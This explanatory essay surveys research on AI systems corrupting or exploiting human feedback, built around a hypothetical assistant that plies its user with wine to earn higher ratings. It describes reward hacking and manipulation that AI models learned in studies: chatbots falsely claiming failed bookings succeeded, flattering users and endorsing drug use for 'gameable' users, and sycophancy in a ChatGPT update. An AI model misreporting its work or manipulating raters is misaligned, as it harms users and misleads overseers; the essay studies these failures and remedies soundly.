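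Emmons makes a similar point about deception in his interview with Filan. He says that he and his co-authors deliberately chose a definition that makes no claims about what goes on inside the agent. He imagines a robot that opens a refrigerator door, which somehow convinces its owner that the robot has cleaned the whole house. Calling this deception would be odd if the robot just wanted to open the fridge. But if the owner gives it a thumbs-up each time, training will select for opening the door, and Emmons thinks the word "deception" then fits much better.

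Everitt and colleagues also leave open whether an agent would need advanced causal reasoning to pursue an instrumental goal, and cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett for the idea that "competence often precedes comprehension". Some readers may still object to saying that such an agent "chooses" to alter her judgement. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention so that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental in achieving its utility. The criteria for finding possible intentions in a diagram are the same as those for incentives. So Ana's diagram allows for an intention to impair her judgement, but attributing one to the assistant would require evidence beyond the diagram.

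Planning does affect which kinds of corruption an agent is likely to find. Each drunken day earns a 9 immediately, so a learner that experiments a little will soon discover this. The drug earns a 2 on the first day, when Ana hates it, so a learner that tries it once may never try it again. An agent with a good model of Ana could predict the later 9s without ever giving her the drug.

In many systems, the person's feedback trains a reward predictor, and the agent maximises the predictor's output. Everitt and Hutter distinguish two reasons why an agent might corrupt the feedback in such a system. The agent has a direct incentive if it corrupts the feedback because the false data will train the predictor to give it higher rewards. It has an indirect incentive if it prefers the same policy for any other reason, for example because the predictor already gives high scores to evenings with wine.

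Everitt and Hutter consider indirect incentives dangerous mainly when the corruption reinforces itself. From the 9 Ana gave while drunk, the predictor would learn that wine makes for a good evening, so the assistant would serve more wine and receive more 9s. If the corrupted feedback doesn't favour further corruption, the agent should eventually stop, and Ana's sober ratings can then correct the predictor. With a direct incentive, the agent might systematically keep feeding the predictor corrupted data. Everitt and Hutter expect that many practical predictors would resist this at first but eventually fail.

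### When the failure occurs

An assessment-maximising agent can corrupt Ana's judgement only if at least one of its available actions would do so. An agent that arranges her evenings easily meets this condition, but a program that only sorted her photographs would have far fewer opportunities.

The error must also raise her ratings enough to make up for the harm. If later days count, the comparison includes them all, and an accurate 3 the next morning can cancel the gain. An error that lowers her ratings gives the agent a reason to protect her judgement.

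The agent also has to find the action, either by trying it or by predicting its effect. A poor learner may settle on quiet dinners because it never tried anything else. Such a limitation offers little long-term protection, since a more capable agent with the same goal would search more widely.

Finally, there must be no honest option with a better rating. If the assistant could arrange a dinner worth 9.5, it would do so and leave the wine alone. An honest option with an equal rating would not reliably prevent corruption. Everitt and Hutter show that when a person supplies the reward directly, any course of events that earns the maximum reward at every step is optimal for the agent, whatever corruption it involves. Even if the assistant could honestly earn a 10 every evening, it would have no reason to prefer that to a drug that made Ana approve of everything. Most evenings deserve less than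 a 10, and on those the assistant would prefer the drug.

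## Have trained AI systems learned to influence their raters?

Trained systems have learned to influence their raters, but mostly without impairing the raters' judgement. A system can earn a rating it does not deserve by misleading the rater about the facts, by exploiting a weakness she already has, or by changing her so that she judges worse. Good evidence shows that training on feedback can lead systems to do the first two. Researchers have also found that chatbots can change people's judgement, but they have not found that a system learned to do this because it raised its ratings.

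Some of the earliest evidence concerned recommender systems. Williams and colleagues credit Kasirzadeh and Evans, among others, with showing empirically that systems trained to maximise user feedback acquire incentives to influence users in harmful ways. For language models, they cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), a study of real people by Wen and colleagues. Training on annotators' feedback led models to mislead the annotators into accepting wrong answers to factual and coding questions as right, so the annotators gave incorrect feedback.

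### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Williams and colleagues' own experiments, from about the same time, produced far more harmful behaviour, although language models played the users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training that behaved well in nearly all of their tests. The simulated users rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with new conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in versions of another model, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

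In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant or an event, but the booking tool failed every time. The users could not see the error and tended to give a low rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if it had not yet tried, or to talk the user out of going. This misled users about the facts, much like the agent in Lang and colleagues' example that suppressed error messages.

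Two other settings rewarded the chatbot for exploiting what users already wanted. Users with strong political opinions got enthusiastic agreement, however extreme their views. In a setting modelled on therapy, users described a temptation and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. One user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medication from the pharmacy to pay for more lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her to keep a close eye on the inventory. She already wanted permission, so the chatbot could get a good rating without changing her judgement.

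In the fourth setting, the closest to Ana's evening, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as drinking, smoking, gambling or neglecting their medication. After the chatbot gave its advice, another language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and the simulation had her do so with that probability. A user who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise her ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead.

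Like Ana's assistant when it pours the wine, the chatbot learned to change what happened to the user because doing so raised its later ratings. But Williams and colleagues had built the good experience into the simulation, which they admit is unrealistic. They attribute the higher ratings to that experience, not to a loss of judgement. A real person who enjoys her first cigarette may be right that she enjoyed it, even if the advice to smoke was bad.

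### Picking out the users who reward bad advice

Most people would probably not approve of a therapist who encouraged them to gamble. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, as few as 2% of whom were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot learned to encourage the gameable users while giving nearly everyone else suitable advice. It could tell them apart because each conversation came with notes about the user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

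The chatbot could also learn to target gameable users from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of each type of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster from this clue than from notes about gullibility, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with people it knew to be gullible. When the notes and opening messages were identical for both types, it could distinguish them only by their replies, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

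In one example, a simulated restaurant owner called Pedro, who is addicted to methamphetamine, has been clean for three days and can barely stay awake at work. He asks whether a small amount would help him get through the week. His notes say that he depends heavily on the chatbot's guidance. A chatbot trained with 10% gameable users told him that he clearly needed the drug and that he was an amazing taxi driver. When the notes instead described him as willing to examine his addiction, the chatbot challenged his belief that he needed the drug and suggested other ways to cope.

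Pedro's case resembles the drugged supervisor of the thought experiments, except that the rater was not drugged when it gave its rating. Training had rewarded this sort of advice because a language model, playing a user who liked it, rated it highly. The therapy conversations had only one turn, so the simulated user rated the advice before he could act on it.

The chatbot's reasons are also uncertain. Williams and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. When the researchers asked the chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering Pedro, it wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back, which looks like a plan to manipulate him. But it had not written out its reasoning during training, and in these tests it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

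Williams and colleagues call all this feedback gaming because, in their view, the chatbot exploits faults in how users already give feedback. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and longer-lasting manipulation, such as changing a user's preferences or values. They concede that their experiments could be described mathematically as either. By their distinction, telling Pedro what he wants to hear is gaming. A chatbot that got him to take the drug so that he would approve of its later advice would be harder to classify, since the drug might change his judgement for only a few hours.

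The experiments also provide little evidence about long-term plans, such as keeping Ana drunk for several days to avoid the hangover. Most conversations lasted one or two turns. When the researchers rewarded the chatbot over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

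### What the remedies did

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. In the therapy setting this barely helped, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Those tests had already missed most of the problem. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no worse on them than the original. A test is unlikely to reveal much if it leaves out the cue that the chatbot has learned to respond to by misbehaving.

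They then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filtering model could see the failed bookings, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

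This makes it harder to protect a rater with a second judge. The filter worked best on advice that any outsider would recognise as harmful. "Are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" might be a reasonable question, and a judge can't tell without knowing why the chatbot asked it.

### Misleading data from sound judges

A system can also learn bad behaviour from reasonable ratings. Suppose the best evenings Ana's assistant plans happen to be at restaurants in one chain. She rates those evenings highly because the food and company are good. Her ratings don't record why she liked them, so the assistant may learn to favour the chain.

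In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) created a situation like this on purpose. They trained the model Qwen2.5-7B so that when a prompt contained the words "can you", its better answers tended to include the word "AI" and its worse answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by how helpful and harmless they were. The researchers paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst and used the pairs for further training.

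In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. The figures were 36.05% and 1.31% when people judged answers in the same way. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself. But training on the rankings raised the share of answers containing the word from 19.4% to nearly 100%.

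An overused word is harmless, but Hahm and colleagues found a similar effect with sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Coca-Cola, and statements favouring the model's own preservation. They used a milder method for these, in which a reward model picks the best of up to 16 answers. All nine biases they tested became more common.

The effect persisted with other judges. Four reward models built by other teams did not reward the word "AI" itself, but they still picked answers containing it because those answers were better. Only removing the difference in quality prevented the effect. Even when those answers were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%.

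The model influenced the feedback only by writing the answers its judges compared. Despite the name "alignment tampering", it did nothing to the judges themselves, who were right about which answers were better. It also needed no awareness that it was in training. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training links quality and bias strongly enough for this to happen naturally. Their experiment does show that the assistant could learn the wrong lesson from Ana even if she were sober, well informed and honest.

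The available remedies reduced the bias but also lowered quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the share of answers containing "AI" to at most 59% and 67%, but the resulting systems had win rates of only 64% and 70% against the original model. A third kind of reward model led to a win rate above 90%, but every answer contained "AI".

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

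On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

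The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

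Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it based on those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

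This is better evidence than a simulation that ratings from real users can help push a commercial system in a bad direction. It is weaker evidence that the system impaired the users' judgement, because they may simply have approved of agreement they already had a weakness for. A model that fuels someone's anger may also make her judge worse, but OpenAI reported no measurements of that and no evidence that angry users gave higher ratings.

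Williams and colleagues suspect that feedback training has contributed to more serious harm. They observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise user feedback. In one, a man died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. They suggest training for engagement could have caused the chatbot's behaviour, but do not show that it did.

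### Does flattery change people's judgement?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both how flattery affects people and how they rate it. They first tested 11 leading models on requests for advice, and the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

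In the most realistic of three experiments on people, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. Half talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and half talked to a version that did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the sycophantic group rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

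The other two experiments asked 1,605 people to imagine themselves in disputes where the Reddit forum had blamed the writer. After reading one sycophantic reply, they felt more strongly that they had been in the right, by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. Telling them that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made no clear difference to their judgements, although they thought less of the reply when they believed an AI had written it.

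Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic answers were much less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may explain part of the effect, since the participants already knew that the other person had a point of view, but the chatbot drew their attention away from it. Alcohol myopia works in a similar way.

This is the strongest evidence here that a chatbot can change how real people judge a matter and get a better rating from them in the same conversation. An important difference from the wine plan is that the researchers chose the chatbot's behaviour, so it had not learned to flatter from these participants' ratings.

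It is also unclear why the ratings rose. A participant might have rated a flattering answer highly because she enjoyed it, whatever she came to believe about the dispute. Or the chatbot might have convinced her that she had behaved well, which made its answer seem accurate. Only in the second case would the change in her judgement have helped the chatbot get a better rating. The experiments show that both ratings and judgements changed, but not that one change caused the other.

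It is also unclear how far flattery itself distorted people's judgement. The experiments compared a chatbot that affirmed people with one that disapproved of them, and had no neutral condition because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the 1.04-point difference could therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more critical of themselves. The forum's verdict gave an independent opinion of who was at fault in the imagined disputes, but for the participants' own conflicts the researchers had only the participants' accounts.

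AI can probably alter people's judgement in ways other than flattery. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) found such changes in all three kinds of judgement. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, which summarises the paper, repeated interaction with AI can amplify people's biases.

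### Distorted judgement in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had another version of Claude classify the conversations. On a test set, over 95% of its classifications were within one level of a human's on a four-level severity scale.

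They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, give her value judgements that were not really her own, or lead her to act in ways that did not fit her values. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of false beliefs. In some of these, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' claims that family members, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three harms, much higher than average.

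Signs that harm had occurred were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In 0.018%, the user had acted against their values. Some people had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, typically commenting something like "it wasn't me".

The harm closest to judgement corruption is a distorted value judgement. In one example from Sharma and colleagues, someone knows that a forest is ecologically important, but an assistant unconsciously pressures her into putting economic needs first. She still has the facts right but evaluates them differently. Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which this had detectably happened. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because they relied on signs such as regret, and a person whose judgement is still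 impaired may see nothing to regret.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of harm received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training on such ratings could reward the riskier behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also report that a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like, sometimes scored the riskier answer higher, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

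It is hard to tell from these conversations whether the AI influenced the user or the user influenced the AI. In the cases involving false beliefs, users most often sought out the distortion and built on it. A person who already wants confirmation may draw out a flattering answer and reward it without any change in her judgement. Research by Moore and colleagues, which *Characterizing the spiral* cites, has the same problem. It found that users talked for longer when chatbots endorsed their delusions, but this was a correlation, and users with stronger delusions may simply talk for longer.

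Moderate and severe risks also rose in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. New versions of Claude came out around then, but the mix of people who gave feedback may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows a trained agent impairing a real person's judgement to raise its own score. To show this, researchers would have to train an agent on real participants' ratings and give it a way to affect how well the participants judge. They would also have to test the participants' judgement separately, before and during training, on questions with known answers.

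Even if judgement got worse as ratings rose, the decline might only be a side effect. The researchers would have to check whether an agent behaved the same way when impairing its raters brought no reward. They could train a second agent with the same powers over its participants, but have it rated by people it could not affect. If only the first agent learned to impair judgement, that would be good evidence that it did so because of the ratings.

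Williams and colleagues did not use real users because repeatedly deploying and retraining their chatbots would have been very expensive and might have been unethical. Giving an agent control over people's drinking would be harder to justify. A milder experiment might let the agent decide how long to continue a session before asking for a rating. Tired people may check answers less carefully, and if they also approved of more bad answers, the agent could learn to wait until they were tired.

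## Can an agent tell which assessments are inaccurate?

If Ana's assistant could recognise the 9 she gave while drunk as an error, its designers could build it to disregard that rating. But the assistant can't tell from her ratings alone which ones are errors. It also needs an assumption about where errors can occur, and with a suitable one it can sometimes work out the true values exactly.

### Why ratings alone are not enough

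Everitt and colleagues (2017) measure failure by regret, which is how much less true value a policy gets on average than the best policy for the same world. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the worlds it considers possible.

They prove a "no free lunch" theorem for an agent that cannot rule out any pattern of true values or corruption. Whatever policy this agent follows, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with another that has the same ratings but reversed true values. On Ana's scale, reversing a value means subtracting it from 10.

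| | Ana's rating | True value | True value in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet dinner | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Heavy-drinking evening | 9 | 4 | 6 |

In the mirror world, Ana overrates the dinner by 4 points and the drinking by 3, and drinking really is the better evening. In both worlds, the assistant receives a rating of 7 for dinner and 9 for drinking. If it always chooses dinner, it has no regret in the first world and a regret of 3 per evening in the second. If it always chooses drinking, the regrets swap. Choosing by coin toss gives an average regret of 1.5 in each world, and no policy can do better in both.

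The general proof has four steps:

1. The agent receives the same data in a world and its mirror image, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total true value of G over t steps in the first world, it earns 10t − G in the second.
2. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the first world. The highest possible total in the mirror world is then 10t − m.
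3. The agent's regret is M − G in the first world and (10t − m) − (10t − G) = G − m in the second. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.
4. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the first world. Choosing the world where this is largest proves the theorem.

Most people would dismiss the mirror world as absurd because they know what wine does to people, but they didn't learn that from Ana's ratings. Everitt and colleagues say the theorem is unsurprising, since allowing every kind of corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. They take the theorem as a reason to state precisely how the two are connected.

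### A few errors can be enough

They next make some generous assumptions. The agent knows that at most q of the states it is unsure about are corrupt. It can reach any state from any other and stay there as long as it likes, and many states have a high true reward. Their Theorem 16 shows that even under these assumptions, an evidence-using agent, which aims for true value and treats ratings only as evidence about it, can do almost as badly as possible, and no better than an assessment-maximising agent.

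Suppose Ana's assistant can arrange ten kinds of evening, and she gives each a different rating from 1 to 10. The assistant knows that at most two ratings are wrong. After trying everything, it settles on the evening it expects to be best, say the one rated 10. But perhaps that evening is really worth 1, and the evening she rated 1 is really worth 10. Only two ratings would then be wrong, so the assistant can't rule this out. If so, it loses 9 points every evening and never finds out, because repeating an evening produces the same rating.

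An agent that distrusts high ratings has the same problem. If it chooses the evening rated 8, there is another possible world in which that evening is the worst. The proof works for almost any prior beliefs, because the bad world can be chosen to fit whichever evening the agent prefers.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that such losses are likely. If errors like these are rare and the agent knows it, the agent should usually do well. The theorem also requires q to be at least 2, so it doesn't cover a case in which at most one of Ana's two evenings has a wrong rating. Even in that case, though, the assistant couldn't tell whether the 9 was accurate, and if it wasn't, the drinking evening could be worth anything.

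### Why watching her behaviour is not enough

The assistant could also watch what Ana does. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a person's reward function, a numerical description of what she values, from her behaviour. They usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips, so if Ana keeps ordering a fourth glass of wine, an assistant using them will conclude that she values it.

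Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what an agent can learn without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents her values, and a "planner" p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. The agent observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any R can be paired with a planner that produces exactly that behaviour, even if the planner has to ignore R to do so, and Ana's behaviour is therefore compatible with any values.

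When many explanations fit, it is natural to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They point out three absurd explanations that do very well by this measure:

- Ana values nothing, and just behaves as she does.
- She values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option.

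Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these explanations contain little else. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an economist's version of the second one: it sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, which fits her behaviour perfectly but generally differs from her true reward.

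Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that reversing both the values and the planner gives an explanation about as complex as the original. If Ana likes good evenings and is fairly competent at arranging them, her behaviour is equally consistent with her hating good evenings and being very bad at avoiding them.

They also conjecture that any sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple way to separate values from mistakes.

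I don't think the conjecture is well supported, because these reasons show that a sensible explanation is complicated but not that a simpler one exists. If Ana's behaviour comes from values and biases, describing them might be the shortest way to describe what she does, and the absurd explanations would need to contain the same description. But the reversed explanation would still be almost as short as the sensible one, so simplicity would be a weak reason to choose between them.

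More observation would not help, because the proofs already assume that the agent knows what Ana would do in every situation, including when she is drunk. The forum post *humans have no values* describes a simple agent that presses one button until someone else flips a switch, then presses a different button until that person flips the switch again. Even if we know all the agent's rules, several reward functions seem plausible. The agent may value pressing the first button, in which case the switch interferes with it, or it may value pressing whichever button it is pressing at the time. Wine could affect Ana as the switch affects this agent.

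Armstrong and Mindermann also apply their model to drugs and other manipulation. If a drug changes what Ana does, she may be pursuing the same values badly, or her values may now include what she wants while drugged. An agent might gamble on the second possibility even if it thinks the first is more likely. Suppose a drug would lower an evening's value from 7 to 6.8 by her usual standard, but would make it worth 10 if her drugged wishes counted. An agent that gives those wishes a 10% chance of counting expects 0.9 × 6.8 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.12 with the drug and 7 without it, so it gives her the drug.

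### Testing her with a known failure

An agent can learn more if it intervenes. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, but she mistakes 30% of its failures for successes. She will come to think it succeeds 65% of the time, and will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does succeed that often. An observer who sees only her choices can only guess which of the two users she is.

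The observer could instead make the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will lose faith in it. A user with confirmation bias, who explains away evidence against what she already believes, may keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that enough forced failures let the observer tell these two users apart as reliably as it likes, provided the biased user starts out confident enough in the option. But the test may not work when the bias doesn't depend on her beliefs. If she sometimes overlooks successes but always recognises failures, she sees a run of failures just as an unbiased user would.

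The assistant could try something similar by arranging a terrible evening and checking whether Ana still rates it a 9 after some wine. This would expose her error only if the designers already knew the evening was terrible.

### What kind of assumption would help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't establish these assumptions. An example would be that Ana judges her evenings accurately when she is sober. People must already share some normative assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

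Such assumptions are easier to make when the goal is obvious. In a game, an analyst can assume that a player who is serving wants to win, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that knowing the reward makes it easier to identify her beliefs. The goal of an evening out is less obvious. The post *Normative assumptions* gives the example of someone who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and the reverse at lunch. Nobody calls this irrational, because preferences normally depend on appetite. Designers who trust only sober ratings are assuming that drunkenness, unlike hunger, makes people misjudge what they prefer.

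Looking inside a person's head might provide further evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently. Alice has a very strong hand, and she calls. She may want his money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same call through different calculations, so someone who could read her thought process might tell them apart. They would also need to know what each part of the process meant, which is much harder with a brain than with a labelled computer program.

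Learning about Ana's errors also carries a risk. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, modelled a recommendation system with different kinds of knowledge about its users. They concluded that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, because it can exploit those irrationalities without providing anything of value. If an assistant that maximises assessments learned exactly when Ana overrates her evenings, it could use that knowledge to get high ratings.

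### Judging a situation from outside it

Under ordinary feedback, Ana rates the drinking evening only while she is drunk, so no other rating can contradict the 9. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which a person can also assess situations they are not currently in. In each state of their model, the agent receives a report about a randomly chosen state. The report is blank if nobody can assess the chosen state from the current one. Possible sources include stories, which can describe almost any situation, and careful evaluations a supervisor gives when the agent is back in the lab.

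In this setting, whether a report can be wrong depends on the state the agent is in when it receives the report, not on the state the report describes. Reports received in an uncorrupted state are always accurate or blank, but those received in a corrupt state may be wrong about anything.

Their example has two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the agent observes a reward of 0 for A while in A, and 1 for B while in B. With decoupled feedback, it observes the rewards of both states from each state, and both times it observes 0 for A and 1 for B. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards.

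| True rewards of A and B | Ordinary feedback | Decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | neither | neither |
| 0 and 0 | B | both |
| 1 and 1 | A | both |
| 1 and 0 | both | both |

Since at most one state is corrupt, ordinary feedback rules out only the last row. Decoupled feedback rules out every row but the first, so the agent learns both true rewards.

Theorem 19 generalises this. The agent can learn every state's true reward if it can get reports on each one from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states of which at most q are corrupt. A report from a safe state is always right. Otherwise, the agent takes a majority vote, which works because at most q reports are wrong and the correct ones, which all agree, outnumber them.

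The agent must also be able to travel between any two states, because it has to collect the reports. The theorem guarantees that collecting them takes a finite, but possibly large, number of steps on average. With ten states, two actions and journeys of at most five steps on average, the proof's upper bound is about 20 million steps. That bound assumes random exploration, and an agent that explores more efficiently should need far fewer.

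### Ana drunk and sober

Suppose the assistant asks Ana twice to rate the drinking evening. She rates it 9 while drunk and 4 when she looks back on it sober. If at most one of these conditions is corrupt, q is 1 and the assistant needs more than two conditions. It has only two, so it can tell that one rating is wrong but not which one. The two states in the earlier example were enough only because their reports agreed.

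The designers could add a third condition, such as being sober but tired. If Ana also rates the evening 4 in that condition, the 9 is outvoted. Asking her again on another drunken night would not help, because the theorem depends on the number of different conditions, not on how many times she answers in each.

The designers have to choose the conditions carefully. If they counted tipsy, drunk and very drunk as three conditions, Ana might give a 9 in each, and the three 9s would outvote a single sober 4. The vote would give the wrong rating because three conditions were corrupt and the designers had allowed for only one. With q = 3, they would need at least seven conditions. The theorem also requires accurate ratings to match exactly. If Ana gave the evening a 4 when sober and a 5 when tired, the designers would have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

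Alternatively, the designers could declare sobriety a safe condition. One sober rating would then be enough for the assistant to learn that the evening was worth 4. But the same two ratings are equally consistent with Ana judging accurately only when drunk, and under that assumption the assistant would learn that the evening was worth 9. The theorem cannot establish that sobriety is safe, so the designers have to assume it.

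### When the assumptions fail

Everitt and colleagues designed these assumptions for sensory faults, such as a sensor that fails in the shower, and say that human irrationality probably calls for different ones. Intoxication falls between the two, since it might affect all of Ana's judgements while it lasts, much as a broken sensor affects every reading. But her evenings could violate the theorem's conditions in several ways.

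Once sober, Ana may not remember the evening. In the bar study described earlier, most of the men could not correctly say the next day how much they had drunk. If Ana says she doesn't know, the assistant has only her drunken rating. If she guesses, she may be wrong even in the supposedly safe condition. The assistant could show her a recording, but it would show what happened better than how it felt, and her enjoyment was part of the evening's true value.

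Her sober ratings may also be biased. Suppose she is ashamed of drinking and, when sober, rates any evening with alcohol 2 points too low. She would then rate the heavy-drinking evening 2 instead of 4, and the assistant would still correctly choose the quiet dinner. But she would also rate a party with one glass of wine 6 instead of 8, and the assistant would wrongly choose the dinner, worth 7. If she had the same bias in every condition, the vote would be unanimous but wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

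A drug that causes dependence is a more serious problem because it could corrupt the conditions the designers use to check the others. Suppose Ana can judge an evening in five conditions and only drunkenness is corrupt. Five is more than 2q, so the vote works. If dependence also distorts her judgement when she is tired or anxious, three of the five are corrupt and the guarantee no longer holds. If it distorts her sober judgement as well, declaring sobriety safe makes things worse, because the assistant will trust whatever she says when sober.

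The designers could list "sober and dependent" as a separate, risky condition. But if the dependence were permanent, the assistant could never return her to the old sober condition to ask about anything new, and the theorem requires that it can move between all states. If the designers didn't list it separately, the assistant's actions would change how reliable "sober" is. Everitt and colleagues assume that each state's corruption stays fixed, and leave open what happens when the agent can influence it.

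The assistant also has to know whether Ana is sober. Everitt and colleagues leave open the case in which the agent can't observe the state accurately. Asking her would be a poor solution because people are bad at estimating their own intoxication.

### Looking for ratings that stand out

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) describes assumptions that can let an agent detect corrupt rewards using ordinary feedback. Designers specify a distance between every pair of states and assume that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than that distance. They also assume that corruption is "spiky", meaning that corrupt rewards break this rule more severely than accurate ones do.

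Suppose the assistant has arranged five dinners, lasting one, two, three, four and five hours, and the designers are confident that each extra hour changes a dinner's true value by at most 1 point. Ana, who took a euphoric drug before the third dinner, rates them 5, 6, 10, 6 and 5. Her 10 differs from each of the other ratings by more than this limit allows, while the other four are consistent with one another.

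The algorithm sorts the states by how badly they break the rule, then removes them one at a time until no violations remain. Here it removes only the third dinner. The remaining ratings show that this dinner's true value is between 5 and 7, and the algorithm cautiously uses 5. Mancuso and colleagues suggest that an agent could also use such ranges to decide which states to ask a supervisor about, though they didn't test this. Ana's assistant could ask her only about the evenings it was least sure of, and do so when she was sober.

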